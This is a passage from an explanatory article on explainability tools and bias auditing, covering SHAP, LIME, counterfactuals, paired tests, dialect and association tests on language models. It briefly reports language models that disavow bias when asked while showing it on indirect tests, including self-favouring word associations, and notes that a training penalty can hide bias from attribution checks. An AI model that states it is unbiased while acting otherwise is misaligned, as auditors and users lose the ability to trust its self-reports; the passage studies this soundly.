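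The first version correctly shows that the formula does not use the group. The second reflects part of the link between address and group. An anti-discrimination body may want to know about that link, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the bank had considered ethnicity. Anyone who receives a SHAP chart needs to know which version produced it.

The first version can also combine features in ways that never occur, such as a northern postcode with a southern telephone code. The model's behaviour on these impossible combinations affects the SHAP values of real people. Günther and colleagues prove an extreme case in which two features are always equal and the model belongs to a simple class of step functions with a known average. SHAP values then provide no information about how the model treats anyone who could exist.

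### Tests on consumer lending

FinRegLab, an American nonprofit research organisation, tested explanation tools on problems that lenders face. Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford led the research, first published in April 2022 and updated in FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). One task was to produce the individual reasons US lenders must give when they refuse credit. FinRegLab compared products from seven companies, including Fiddler, SolasAI and Zest AI, with open-source tools such as SHAP.

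The researchers judged the tools on fidelity, consistency and usability. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a short paper from the same study, treats usability in fair lending as the ability to find a less discriminatory alternative model. This is a harder test than charting important features. In the toy model, SHAP points to the address, but someone still has to find out whether a model without it would predict repayment just as well.

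FinRegLab followed the tests with a policy analysis, summarised in *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). FinRegLab concluded that the tools "hold promise" and that guidance from regulators could make lenders use them more consistently. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2025 proposal to drop the effects test from Regulation B would remove one reason for lenders to search for less discriminatory models.

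### Finding biased decisions in hate-speech detection

Developers train hate-speech detectors on comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. A detector can learn from these labels to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attribution can detect this bias.

The researchers took online comments from two collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, selecting those that mentioned race, gender or religion without slurs. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as detectors, and prompted three larger ones (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) to do the same job. To measure bias, they swapped the identity words in each comment, for example "black" for "white", and recorded how much the model's confidence in its verdict changed. They then checked how closely this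 change tracked the attribution scores of the identity words, using 16 variants of attribution methods.

The table shows the correlations between the scores and the measured bias for race in Civil Comments. A value of 1 would mean the scores track the bias perfectly, and 0 would mean they don't track it at all. The last column comes from a separate test with human readers.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3 4B | Human readers |
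|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size only | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Occlusion, with direction | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Gradient times input, size only | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Occlusion worked best on BERT. This is not very surprising, since deleting an identity word is similar to swapping it, which is how the researchers measured bias. On Qwen3 4B, the correlations were weaker and the size-only gradient scores did best. SHAP, the best-known method in the table, was nearly useless on that model.

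Even a modest correlation can help an auditor decide where to look. Wang and colleagues split 4,000 of Qwen3 4B's predictions into halves by gradient score. Swapping the identity words changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the upper half and 0.1 in the lower. They also asked language models to judge whether each prediction relied on bias. Qwen3 4B flagged only 86 predictions, and these were less biased on average than the rest. The larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, with an average change of 4.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the others. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are weak evidence of how well a language model could do the job today.

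Attribution was less reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. The researchers applied debiasing techniques to the detectors, then ranked the original and altered versions by their average attribution score on identity words. No attribution method consistently did as well as swapping the identity words in a few hundred comments and measuring the change. The swapping test also usually takes less computing. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing alters the attributions, so scores from two versions are not comparable. A regulator who compared two companies' models by their attribution charts might have the same problem.

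The researchers also used attribution to reduce bias, by adding a penalty to BERT's training whenever the model relied heavily on identity words. With integrated gradients, the gap between the shares of toxic comments missed when they mentioned black people and when they mentioned white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. But the gap in accuracy between the two sets of comments grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even in the version chosen with that gap in mind. Results for other methods and kinds of bias were often better, though they didn't all improve the same measure of fairness.

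A penalty like this could hide a model's bias from the attribution method without removing it. Wang and colleagues checked for this in the retrained BERT models. Occlusion and most of the size-only gradient scores still tracked the bias, but attention scores became much less reliable, especially when the penalty had targeted attention. An auditor would therefore be better off using a different method from the one the developer used in the penalty.

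### Faithfulness and the human readers

A more faithful explanation is not necessarily better at finding bias. A common test of faithfulness is to delete the highest-scoring words and measure how far the model's confidence falls. On BERT, the DecompX method scored highest on this test, at 16.1, but its correlation with bias was only 0.40. Size-only occlusion scored just 0.8 on faithfulness, but its correlation with bias was 0.66. Wang and colleagues point out that the faithfulness test depends on the scores of all the words, while finding bias depends only on the scores of the identity words. A legal requirement for faithful explanations would therefore not guarantee explanations that expose discrimination.

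In the test with human readers, six people judged 48 comments related to race that BERT or Qwen3 4B had classified correctly. After judging each comment, they saw several explanations of the model's classification and rated how easy each one was to interpret and how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. Their bias ratings followed the measured bias most closely with size-only occlusion. They found the size-only gradient scores easiest to interpret, and those scores had worked well in the automatic test, but they hardly helped the readers judge the model's bias.

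Four of the six readers said that explanations without a direction were more helpful for finding bias because they contained less noise. This result is promising for auditors, but the sample was small. The readers did not rate the model's bias without an explanation, so the test cannot show how much the explanations improved their judgement.

### Stereotypes without gendered words

The hate-speech study used lists of identity words, but gender stereotypes often appear in words that such lists leave out. In *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) trained a BERT model to recognise short statements that express gender stereotypes. They asked three crowd workers to highlight the words that made each statement stereotypical, and compared these with the words that four attribution methods scored highest.

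Overlap was calculated as the number of words that both the workers and a method picked, divided by the number that either picked. On 1,328 statements where at least two workers had agreed on some words, the overlap was 32% for LIME, 37% for integrated gradients and 38% for both SHAP and attention. Combining the methods barely raised the best figure. More than 95% of the words that the methods picked were not explicitly gendered, and they rarely included pronouns such as "he" and "she". The methods mostly emphasised adjectives and verbs connected with character traits and gender roles.

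The explanations could be right despite the low overlap, because people highlighted words that struck them as stereotypical, while the model may have responded to others. The workers also disagreed a good deal with each other. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who checks only the scores of words like "woman" could miss a model that marks down "caring" or "supportive", which may act as proxies for gender. Swapping "she" for "he" might not reveal this either, since the adjectives stay the same.

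LIME also disagreed with the other methods. SHAP, integrated gradients and attention overlapped with one another by 93% to 96%, but with LIME by only 65% to 67%. LIME picked fewer words overall but more of the explicitly gendered ones. A company that chose LIME might therefore report more reliance on gendered words than one that chose SHAP, even if both used the same model. The choice of method matters more when whoever makes it has an interest in the result.

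Some of this disagreement comes from biases in the methods themselves. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so over many sequences an unbiased method should have ranked every position and every kind of token as most important equally often. None of the six methods did. On sequences of full stops and commas, the deviation for simple gradients, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients were more even across positions, at 0.11 and 0.16, but in ModernBERT they favoured full stops over commas.

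The effect was smaller when the models had learned a real task. Kamp and colleagues trained both models to recognise statements about causes, with three relevant sentences in each text, and tested the sentences in every order. BERT's attributions slightly favoured the last sentence. These preferences could mislead someone auditing a recruitment model. A candidate's name is usually at the top of a CV, so a method that favours the start of a text might exaggerate the name's influence. Standard faithfulness tests did not detect the preferences in the random-label experiment.

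### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

An explanation method can be accurate on average and still describe a model's treatment of one group badly. Suppose the toy bank summarised its model as "we approve people with a good income and no arrears". This matches the model's decision for 87.5% of applicants overall, but for 95% of group Q and only 80% of group P. The match is worse for group P because the summary leaves out the northerners who get loans despite their arrears. Under the summary, the bank would approve 25% of each group, so the explanation hides the entire gap in approval rates.

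Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that this connection is exact. For each person, take the explanation's prediction minus the model's, and average these errors within each group. Then:

gap in the explanation − gap in the model = average error in P − average error in Q

In the example, the left side is 0 − 15 and the right side is (25 − 45) − (25 − 30), so both equal −15 percentage points. An explanation preserves the approval gap only if its average errors are the same in both groups, which high overall accuracy does not guarantee.

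Balagopalan and colleagues measured such differences in data on income, law students, hospital patients and criminal defendants. When LIME explained a neural network trained to predict income, its agreement with the model differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women. For a network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the overall average. The differences were much smaller for logistic regression, a simpler kind of model. SHAP showed no differences when its explanations used every feature, but it did when the researchers limited them to fewer. Short explanations are easier to read, so anyone writing them for consumers faces a trade-off between readability and equal agreement across groups.

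The group that got the worst explanations was not always the minority. Training the explanation method to put more weight on the cases it got wrong narrowed some gaps but did not close them. Using only features that revealed little about sex brought the accuracy gaps in the hospital data close to zero, which suggests that proxies for sex were partly responsible. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also reports differences between groups, most clearly in how well explanations matched the model and in how many features they used.

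Later work found similar problems in language models. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2026) used 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions that differed only in their gendered words. A correct explanation of a model that classifies these sentences by gender should highlight exactly those words. Explanations of BERT became more accurate when the researchers retrained more of the model, particularly the layers that turn words into numbers. Associations that BERT learned from its original training texts seem to have affected the explanations.

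Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, used the female and male versions of these sentences, along with a set of stereotypes and a US dataset on reoffending. They compared the quality of explanations for female and male inputs across five language models, six attribution methods and seven quality measures. The difference was statistically significant in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations. It persisted when they trained two models from scratch on only the gender-balanced sentences, so biased training texts cannot be the whole cause.

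That headline figure needs careful reading because only 54.8% of the combinations also passed the researchers' threshold for effect size, and statisticians conventionally call an effect at that threshold small. The differences were most frequent when the model's task was to predict gender. In the models trained from scratch, two of the faithfulness measures favoured the female sentences, so women did not always get the worse explanations. Still, the results give auditors a good reason to check the quality of explanations separately for each group.

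### What one explanation lets its recipient conclude

Someone who receives an explanation usually wants to know more than what happened in their own case, such as whether the model would treat a similar person the same way or what would happen if their circumstances changed. Günther and colleagues examine when an explanation can support any such conclusion.

Günther and colleagues start with what the recipient of an explanation already knows, which is the type of model and its output for one person. Many models of that type could have produced the same output, and the explanation rules out those that would have come with a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if this also narrows down how the model could treat other people. More precisely, an explanation is informative if, for a random sample of n other people, there is a positive chance that it reduces the number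 of different combinations of outputs that the possible models could give them. A method is fully uninformative for a type of model if its explanations almost never reduce that number, however large the sample.

The toy loan model passes this test if the recipient knows enough about it. An applicant who knows that the bank adds up fixed points for three yes/no features, and that half of all applicants have each feature, can double the SHAP values to get the weights of 40, 30 and 20. With the average score of 45, they can then work out any applicant's score.

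Most methods fail without such knowledge. The table summarises the theorems. It includes anchors and counterfactuals. Anchors are rules, such as "income above €40,000 and no arrears", that cover people who mostly get the same decision. Counterfactuals are changed inputs that get a different decision.

| Method | Fully uninformative for | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | The gradient is limited in size and cannot change faster than a set rate |
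| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | The tree has no more than a set number of levels |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | The tree has no more than a set number of levels |
| Anchor without exceptions | None of the tree models studied | No limit on the tree is necessary |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions | The tree has no more than a set number of levels |
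| Nearest possible counterfactual | None of the types studied | No limit on the model is necessary |

The proof for SHAP uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for real or hypothetical people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If features such as income can take any value, a random sample of other people will almost certainly contain nobody who shares one. A tree with unlimited levels can therefore give everyone in that sample any outputs at all without changing the applicant's SHAP values. The result holds even for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, where SHAP recovers every contribution correctly. If a feature's contribution can jump between any two values, knowing what an income of €31,204 contributed doesn't help predict what €31,205 would contribute.

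Günther and colleagues prove that the methods that fail for one explanation also fail for any finite number of them. A consumer group that gathered a thousand SHAP charts still could not rule out any pattern of treatment for other applicants unless it knew something about the model's complexity.

The theorems are about certainty, which limits their practical implications. Real credit models do not have unlimited depth, and a recipient who finds wild jumps unlikely may reasonably treat an explanation as evidence. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future research, and accept that explanations can help developers debug a model. An explanation can also be informative without being useful. A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 endings, so knowing its depth may narrow the possibilities only very slightly. The theorems cover only models that work with tables of data,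 not language models.

A refused applicant who is told "your arrears lost you 15 points" cannot conclude that clearing the arrears would secure the loan, or that the bank treats other people's arrears the same way. The bank could add a guarantee about how its model behaves, for instance that it refuses every southern applicant with arrears. This guarantee is true of the toy model and is an anchor without exceptions. The applicant would then know how the model treats other southern applicants with arrears, and that the address matters.

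## Counterfactual explanations and paired tests

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed a decision, such as "with no arrears, you would have got the loan". Auditors use the same idea in paired tests, running the model on two inputs that differ in one attribute, such as the name on a CV, and comparing the outputs. Neither method requires anyone to look inside the model, so both work on a credit formula and on a language model. A counterfactual explanation usually comes from a program that searches for any small change that reverses the decision, whereas in a paired test the auditor picks an attribute first and then checks whether changing it affects the output.

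### Searching for a small change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search as an optimisation problem. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant. If f is the model, x the applicant's data and y′ the output the applicant wanted, the counterfactual x′ solves:

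minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an output that misses the target. The second, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The number λ sets how much the first term counts, and the program keeps raising it until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

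MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between an applicant's value and the median. Dividing by it puts euros of income and years of age on a comparable scale. Because the formula adds up absolute differences, it tends to produce solutions that change only a few features, and these solutions are easier to read.

The southern applicant with a good income and some arrears (I=1, A=0, Z=0) would get the loan with either a clean record, which gives a score of 70, or a North address, which gives 60. Half of all applicants have each feature, so the two changes are equally distant from the real data. If the target is an approval, the formula ranks them equally. If the bank instead sets the target at a score of exactly 60, the formula ranks the North address first, because a clean record overshoots by ten points.

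The CJEU left open which changes a company has to mention, so the lender may be able to choose to mention the arrears. That explanation would be true and useful, since applicants can pay off arrears more easily than they can move house. But if the lender reports nothing else, applicants won't learn from the explanation that their district also affected the decision.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the method on data about American law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and scores on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). They knew that models trained on these data are biased against Black students. For each of five students, they then searched for changes to the inputs that would make the predicted grade average.

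The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the first search produced race values such as 0.9 and −0.3. The researchers then restricted race to 0 or 1 and adopted the distance formula above. In the new results, one Black student would have needed to be white and to have an LSAT score of 33.5 instead of 28. The counterfactuals changed race for both Black students but for none of the three white students.

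A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on it, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. The white students' explanations alone therefore do not show that the network ignored race. Wachter and colleagues, who warn against this inference, recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to detect systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

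### Changing the applicant or challenging the decision

Advice to clear the arrears assumes that the bank was right to refuse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish this kind of help, called recourse, from contestability. Recourse tells people how to change their circumstances to get a different decision next time, whereas contestability gives them evidence that the decision was wrong so that they can have it reversed.

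They divide errors into four levels. The table applies these to lending, with the strongest grounds for reversing a refusal at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The applicant would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic | The applicant's true data justify a loan at the risk the bank accepts | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
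| Wrong decision somewhere | The bank decides wrongly about the applicant or someone with similar data | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Inaccuracy somewhere | The model's estimate is wrong for the applicant or someone with similar data | A LIME weight that conflicts with a correct intuition |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations from standard methods reach only the two lower levels. Most models get some cases wrong, so an error in a similar case is a poor reason to reverse a particular decision.

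### An error somewhere nearby

In a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a decision tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. This conflicts with the intuition that nearly identical applications should get the same decision. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight for this applicant, as if asking for more money made someone more creditworthy. The tree is behaving oddly, but the applicant cannot tell whether it should have approved the smaller loan or should refuse the larger one.

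The example shows what can happen but not how often. Freiesleben and colleagues picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. They had also let the tree grow without limit, and it classified about 68% of the test applicants correctly, compared with about 70% if it had called everyone creditworthy.

Their general argument applies beyond this tree. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but its model doubles the true chance for people below that threshold. The model estimates 40% for an applicant whose true chance is 20%, so the bank refuses the loan. It estimates 52% for a very similar applicant whose true chance is 26%, so the bank lends. The first applicant can use a counterfactual to prove that the bank treats similar people differently. But the bank was right to refuse the first applicant, and its mistake was lending to the second.

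A conflict with LIME proves even less. In the same constructed example, the model's estimate falls as the true chance rises above 50%, and LIME correctly shows this for an applicant with a true chance of 60% and an estimate of 80%. The decisions about applicants close to this one are all still correct, because their true chances and estimates are all above 50%.

Anchors are rules that cover people who mostly get the same decision, and they have a similar limitation. An anchor might show that a bank refuses nearly everyone who wants a long loan and has little in their current account. A customer may know that people with large savings should get a loan anyway. If enough people fit both descriptions, the bank must be deciding wrongly about some of them, though perhaps not about this customer.

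This argument applies to the toy bank's North counterfactual. If living in the North has no bearing on repayment, the bank is wrong either to refuse the southerner with arrears or to approve the northerner with arrears. It could admit the inconsistency and correct it by refusing both.

### Three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose other evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. One kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting weights, and other choices would have produced different models with similar accuracy. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 30 approve an applicant whom the other 70 refuse. Then at least 30 of the models are wrong about this applicant, whichever answer is right.

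The 30% figure describes how often the bank's training process produces a model that gets this person wrong, not the chance that this refusal was wrong. If the applicant really is a bad risk, the refusal was correct however many other models disagree. Still, a bank would find it hard to defend a refusal that depended on a random starting point.

Applicants can also show that the bank used incorrect data, for instance if its search of public records turned up someone else with the same name. They need to see their data and be able to check what the model would have decided with the corrected values. The last kind of evidence is relevant information that the model never considered. For example, a student whose essay was flagged by cheating-detection software could produce dated drafts. This is harder to automate because the decision-maker usually has no model that can weigh arbitrary new facts.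 The two sides therefore have to negotiate.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this, since it lets them express their point of view and its preamble calls for measures to correct inaccurate data. They acknowledge that training extra models costs money and that answering people's queries may expose trade secrets.

All three kinds of evidence depend on lenders' own standards, which is a weakness if those standards came from prejudiced people. Any models that matched the toy bank's loan officers perfectly would agree on all eight kinds of applicant, so the southerner with arrears could not cite a disagreement between them. The bank's data about this applicant are correct too. A good explanation for the arrears might win this applicant a loan, but other southerners would still face the same rule. Freiesleben and colleagues set bias and proxies aside,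 and note that correctness is a problematic standard when the data reflect discrimination.

Their approach could work better if the bank predicted repayment. The officers never lent to southerners with arrears, so the bank would have no repayment records for them. Models equally accurate on everyone else might well disagree about this group, which would show that the bank was guessing.

### When the changed feature is forbidden

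If a bank rejects a woman it would have approved had she been a man, one of those two decisions is wrong. That is weak evidence that she would have repaid the loan, but it can be strong evidence of discrimination. She has a complaint whether the bank was too strict with her or would have been too lenient with a man.

Huang and Grote (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They ask whether an explanation is compelling enough to trigger a review, which is a lower standard than reversing the decision. They argue that a counterfactual such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may meet this standard on its own. Other cases require more evidence, such as that of Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs because of his low scores on personality tests.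 A counterfactual could show that the scores mattered, but Behm would still have to show that the disorder had lowered them and that it was irrelevant to the work, which he could support with reports from earlier jobs.

The main difficulty is getting the right counterfactual, because many can be true of one decision. Those that help people contest the decision usually differ from those that help them get a better result next time. Advice for next time has to concern features people can change, while evidence of discrimination often concerns features they cannot, such as race or age. A company that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can therefore give helpful advice while concealing evidence that it discriminated.

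Checking forbidden features one at a time can miss bias that depends on a combination of them. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject a candidate if she were white or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. Testing every combination takes three checks for two yes/no features and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records so they can find errors in the data. A mortgage applicant whose bank has miscalculated her debts might have to read many counterfactuals before one exposed the mistake, but she could spot it in her file immediately.

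More broadly, they propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and previous cases. The limit protects other people's data and makes the model harder to copy. In the toy model, an applicant could learn the decisions for every possible profile with just seven questions, which shows why a company might insist on a limit.

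In the toy bank, this proposal works better than a counterfactual chosen by the lender. The southern applicant could ask "what if I lived in the North?" and learn that they would have got the loan. But someone has to think of that question, and asking "what if I belonged to group P?" wouldn't help, because the model has no feature for group membership. District also isn't usually a prohibited ground of discrimination. To build a case of indirect discrimination, the applicant would need to know where the two groups live, which a case worker might be able to tell them.

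### From job applications to language models

Paired tests of employers are older than machine learning. In an American experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs and varied the names at random. CVs with names such as Emily and Greg got about 50% more callbacks than CVs with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. An employer might notice two identical CVs, so researchers usually vary other details too and compare averages over many applications. An auditor testing a model can submit the same CV twice and change only the name. If the model's output is partly random, the auditor has to repeat the test or compare the probabilities that the model gives each answer.

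Auditors can vary attributes that no discrimination law mentions. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models prefer items with pitches written by a language model. On average, the models chose these items more often than people did. If models judge job applications the same way, candidates who write their own could be at a disadvantage.

### A test with dialect

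*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method in which linguists ask listeners to judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. The researchers gave language models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English without mentioning race. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers followed each text with a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models gave to next words such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

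The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into the standard dialect. It also used tweets that were not translations of each other, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things. Results from the two sets were broadly consistent, so the published figures combine them. The 12 models were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

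The models associated African American English with adjectives more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments since 1933. But when the prompts named African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. A regulator who only asked these models directly about race would have concluded that they were free of prejudice.

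The dialect also affected decisions. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious occupations. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, conviction was the more probable verdict in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for the standard dialect. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models favoured a death sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for the standard dialect. Since the test varied little except the writing, these differences show that the writing alone could change the result. The percentages do not predict what would happen in practice, because no real court would decide a case from one tweet.

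The researchers tested whether the models were biased against dialects or errors in general. Their tests with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with garbled text showed that such a bias did not adequately explain the results. Larger models showed less prejudice when a prompt named the group and more when only the dialect revealed it.

Training on human ratings did not remove the dialect bias. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of adjectives for African Americans as a named group rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had. For dialect, the scores were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest this is because developers remove the racism they know about, while common sets of ratings contain no examples that teach models to treat the dialects equally.

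### Word associations and decisions

Psychologists have long used the Implicit Association Test to look for associations that people do not report. The test measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted it for language models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. Reaction times would mean little for a language model, so their prompt gives the model a list of words and asks it to write one of two names or group labels after each.

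Their preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), defines the score for a pair such as "girl" and "boy" as:

bias = (share of girl's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of boy's words that fit the stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. In a typical answer, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities words and two science words, and "boy" with two humanities words and five science words, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white", it paired all eight negative words with "black" and all eight positive words with "white", for a score of 1.

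Bai and colleagues used 33,600 prompts to test eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21. By contrast, on an existing test of open prejudice, GPT-4 had correctly answered 98% of the time that it lacked enough information.

The highest racial scores warrant some caution because "black" has negative meanings unrelated to people, as in "a black day". The scores were lower when the researchers used African or Arab names, and they found no bias against Asian or Hispanic names on this test.

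Bai and colleagues also tested whether the associations affected the models' decisions. In one task, the model wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend white candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones. Across models, the decisions also showed bias on 19 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in the word test. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7.

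Much of the bias disappeared when GPT-4 was asked about one person at a time. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities. An auditor who submits CVs separately might therefore miss a bias that appears when an employer asks for a ranking. But Bai and colleagues designed their comparisons to bring out stereotypes, and every answer had to give someone the secretarial job. The results show that the models can discriminate in this way, but an employer's own prompts might produce much more or much less bias.

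### Newer models and the version under test

Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The gap between models' statements about bias and their results on indirect tests has lasted longer. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that training models to behave acceptably increased their bias on word-association tasks. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites further evidence that techniques for reducing open bias may leave these associations unchanged.

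Mahzarin Banaji, a psychologist who helped create the original test for humans, gave a more recent account in Social Science Space's *Mahzarin Banaji on Social Cognition* (2026). Banaji said that models now answer questions about their own biases with careful disclaimers but still show bias on association tasks. In one series of tests, at least three leading models paired good words with their own names and bad words with a competitor's, but called such favouritism wrong when asked about it. Banaji gave no figures or version numbers for these tests, so the interview is evidence that the gap between models' answers and their associations persists, but it doesn't show how large the gap is.

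Banaji's team also found that the self-preference appeared on the public website but vanished when they used the developers' interface, which was supposed to provide the same model. A student traced the difference to one line in the website's hidden instructions that gave the model's name. When the team added that line through the interface, the preference returned. A regulator who tests a model through a developer's interface could miss a bias that an employer's instructions bring out, so the test should include the instructions the employer uses.

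### What a swap can miss

In the toy bank, an auditor could add a group label to every application and run each one twice, once as P and once as Q. No decision would change, because the formula ignores the label. The bank could truthfully report that it had passed the test, even though it approves 45% of group P and 30% of group Q.

Swapping the district changes the decision for everyone with a good income and some arrears, who make up a quarter of applicants. The table shows the approval rate for each group.

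| Test | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Real applications | 45% | 30% |
| Group label swapped | 45% | 30% |
| District swapped | 30% | 45% |
| Everyone in the North | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone in the South | 25% | 25% |

When everyone's district is swapped, the groups trade approval rates, which confirms that the address accounts for the whole gap. The bank's overall approval rate stays at 37.5%, however, because as many people gain a loan as lose one. To see the effect, the auditor has to count individual reversals or compare the northern version of every application with the southern version.

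This test works because the toy model has one obvious proxy. Real applications contain many proxies, and an auditor may not suspect the one that matters. Researchers have begun to automate the search for attributes to swap. In hiring tests, some have edited the model's internal signals for race and sex instead of changing the CV.

Changing one proxy at a time can also understate the disadvantage people face. Someone's dialect, district, school and first name may all point to the same group, and a swap that changes only the name leaves the rest unchanged. This is why Hofmann and colleagues also used tweets that were not translations of each other. Such comparisons are closer to real life, but they make it harder to tell whether the model responded to the dialect or the subject matter.

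Even a clear result from the district swap does not establish indirect discrimination, because the swap would reverse just as many decisions if both groups were spread evenly across the districts and had equal approval rates.

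## Looking for bias inside a language model

A paired test shows whether a language model's answer changes when a name or dialect changes. If the answer stays the same, the auditor still doesn't know whether a different prompt would bring out a bias. Some researchers therefore study the numbers a model computes between reading a text and answering it. A large language model computes millions of these for every application it reads, while the toy bank's model has none to study because it goes straight from three yes/no features to a score.

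### Words as vectors

A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, a list of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes a system that uses 300 numbers for each word.

Differences between vectors can also carry meaning. Jin and Harrasse give a well-known example in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*: subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "sister" from "brother". This shared difference is a direction corresponding to gender.

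Researchers usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and they point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0, so they are perpendicular.

Older systems gave each word one fixed vector. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) points out that in newer systems a word's vector depends on its context. The model passes the text through dozens of layers, and each layer recalculates the vectors using the surrounding words, so "black" has different vectors in "black paint" and "Black applicants". Researchers call these recalculated vectors activations. By the end of a job application, the activations can contain a good deal of information about the applicant, including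 details that aren't in the application.

### The word-embedding association test

The oldest of these methods works on fixed vectors, which researchers call word embeddings. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test for embeddings, and *Science* published the final version in 2017. The test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w it computes:

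s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

It then compares the two sets of target words:

effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across X and Y

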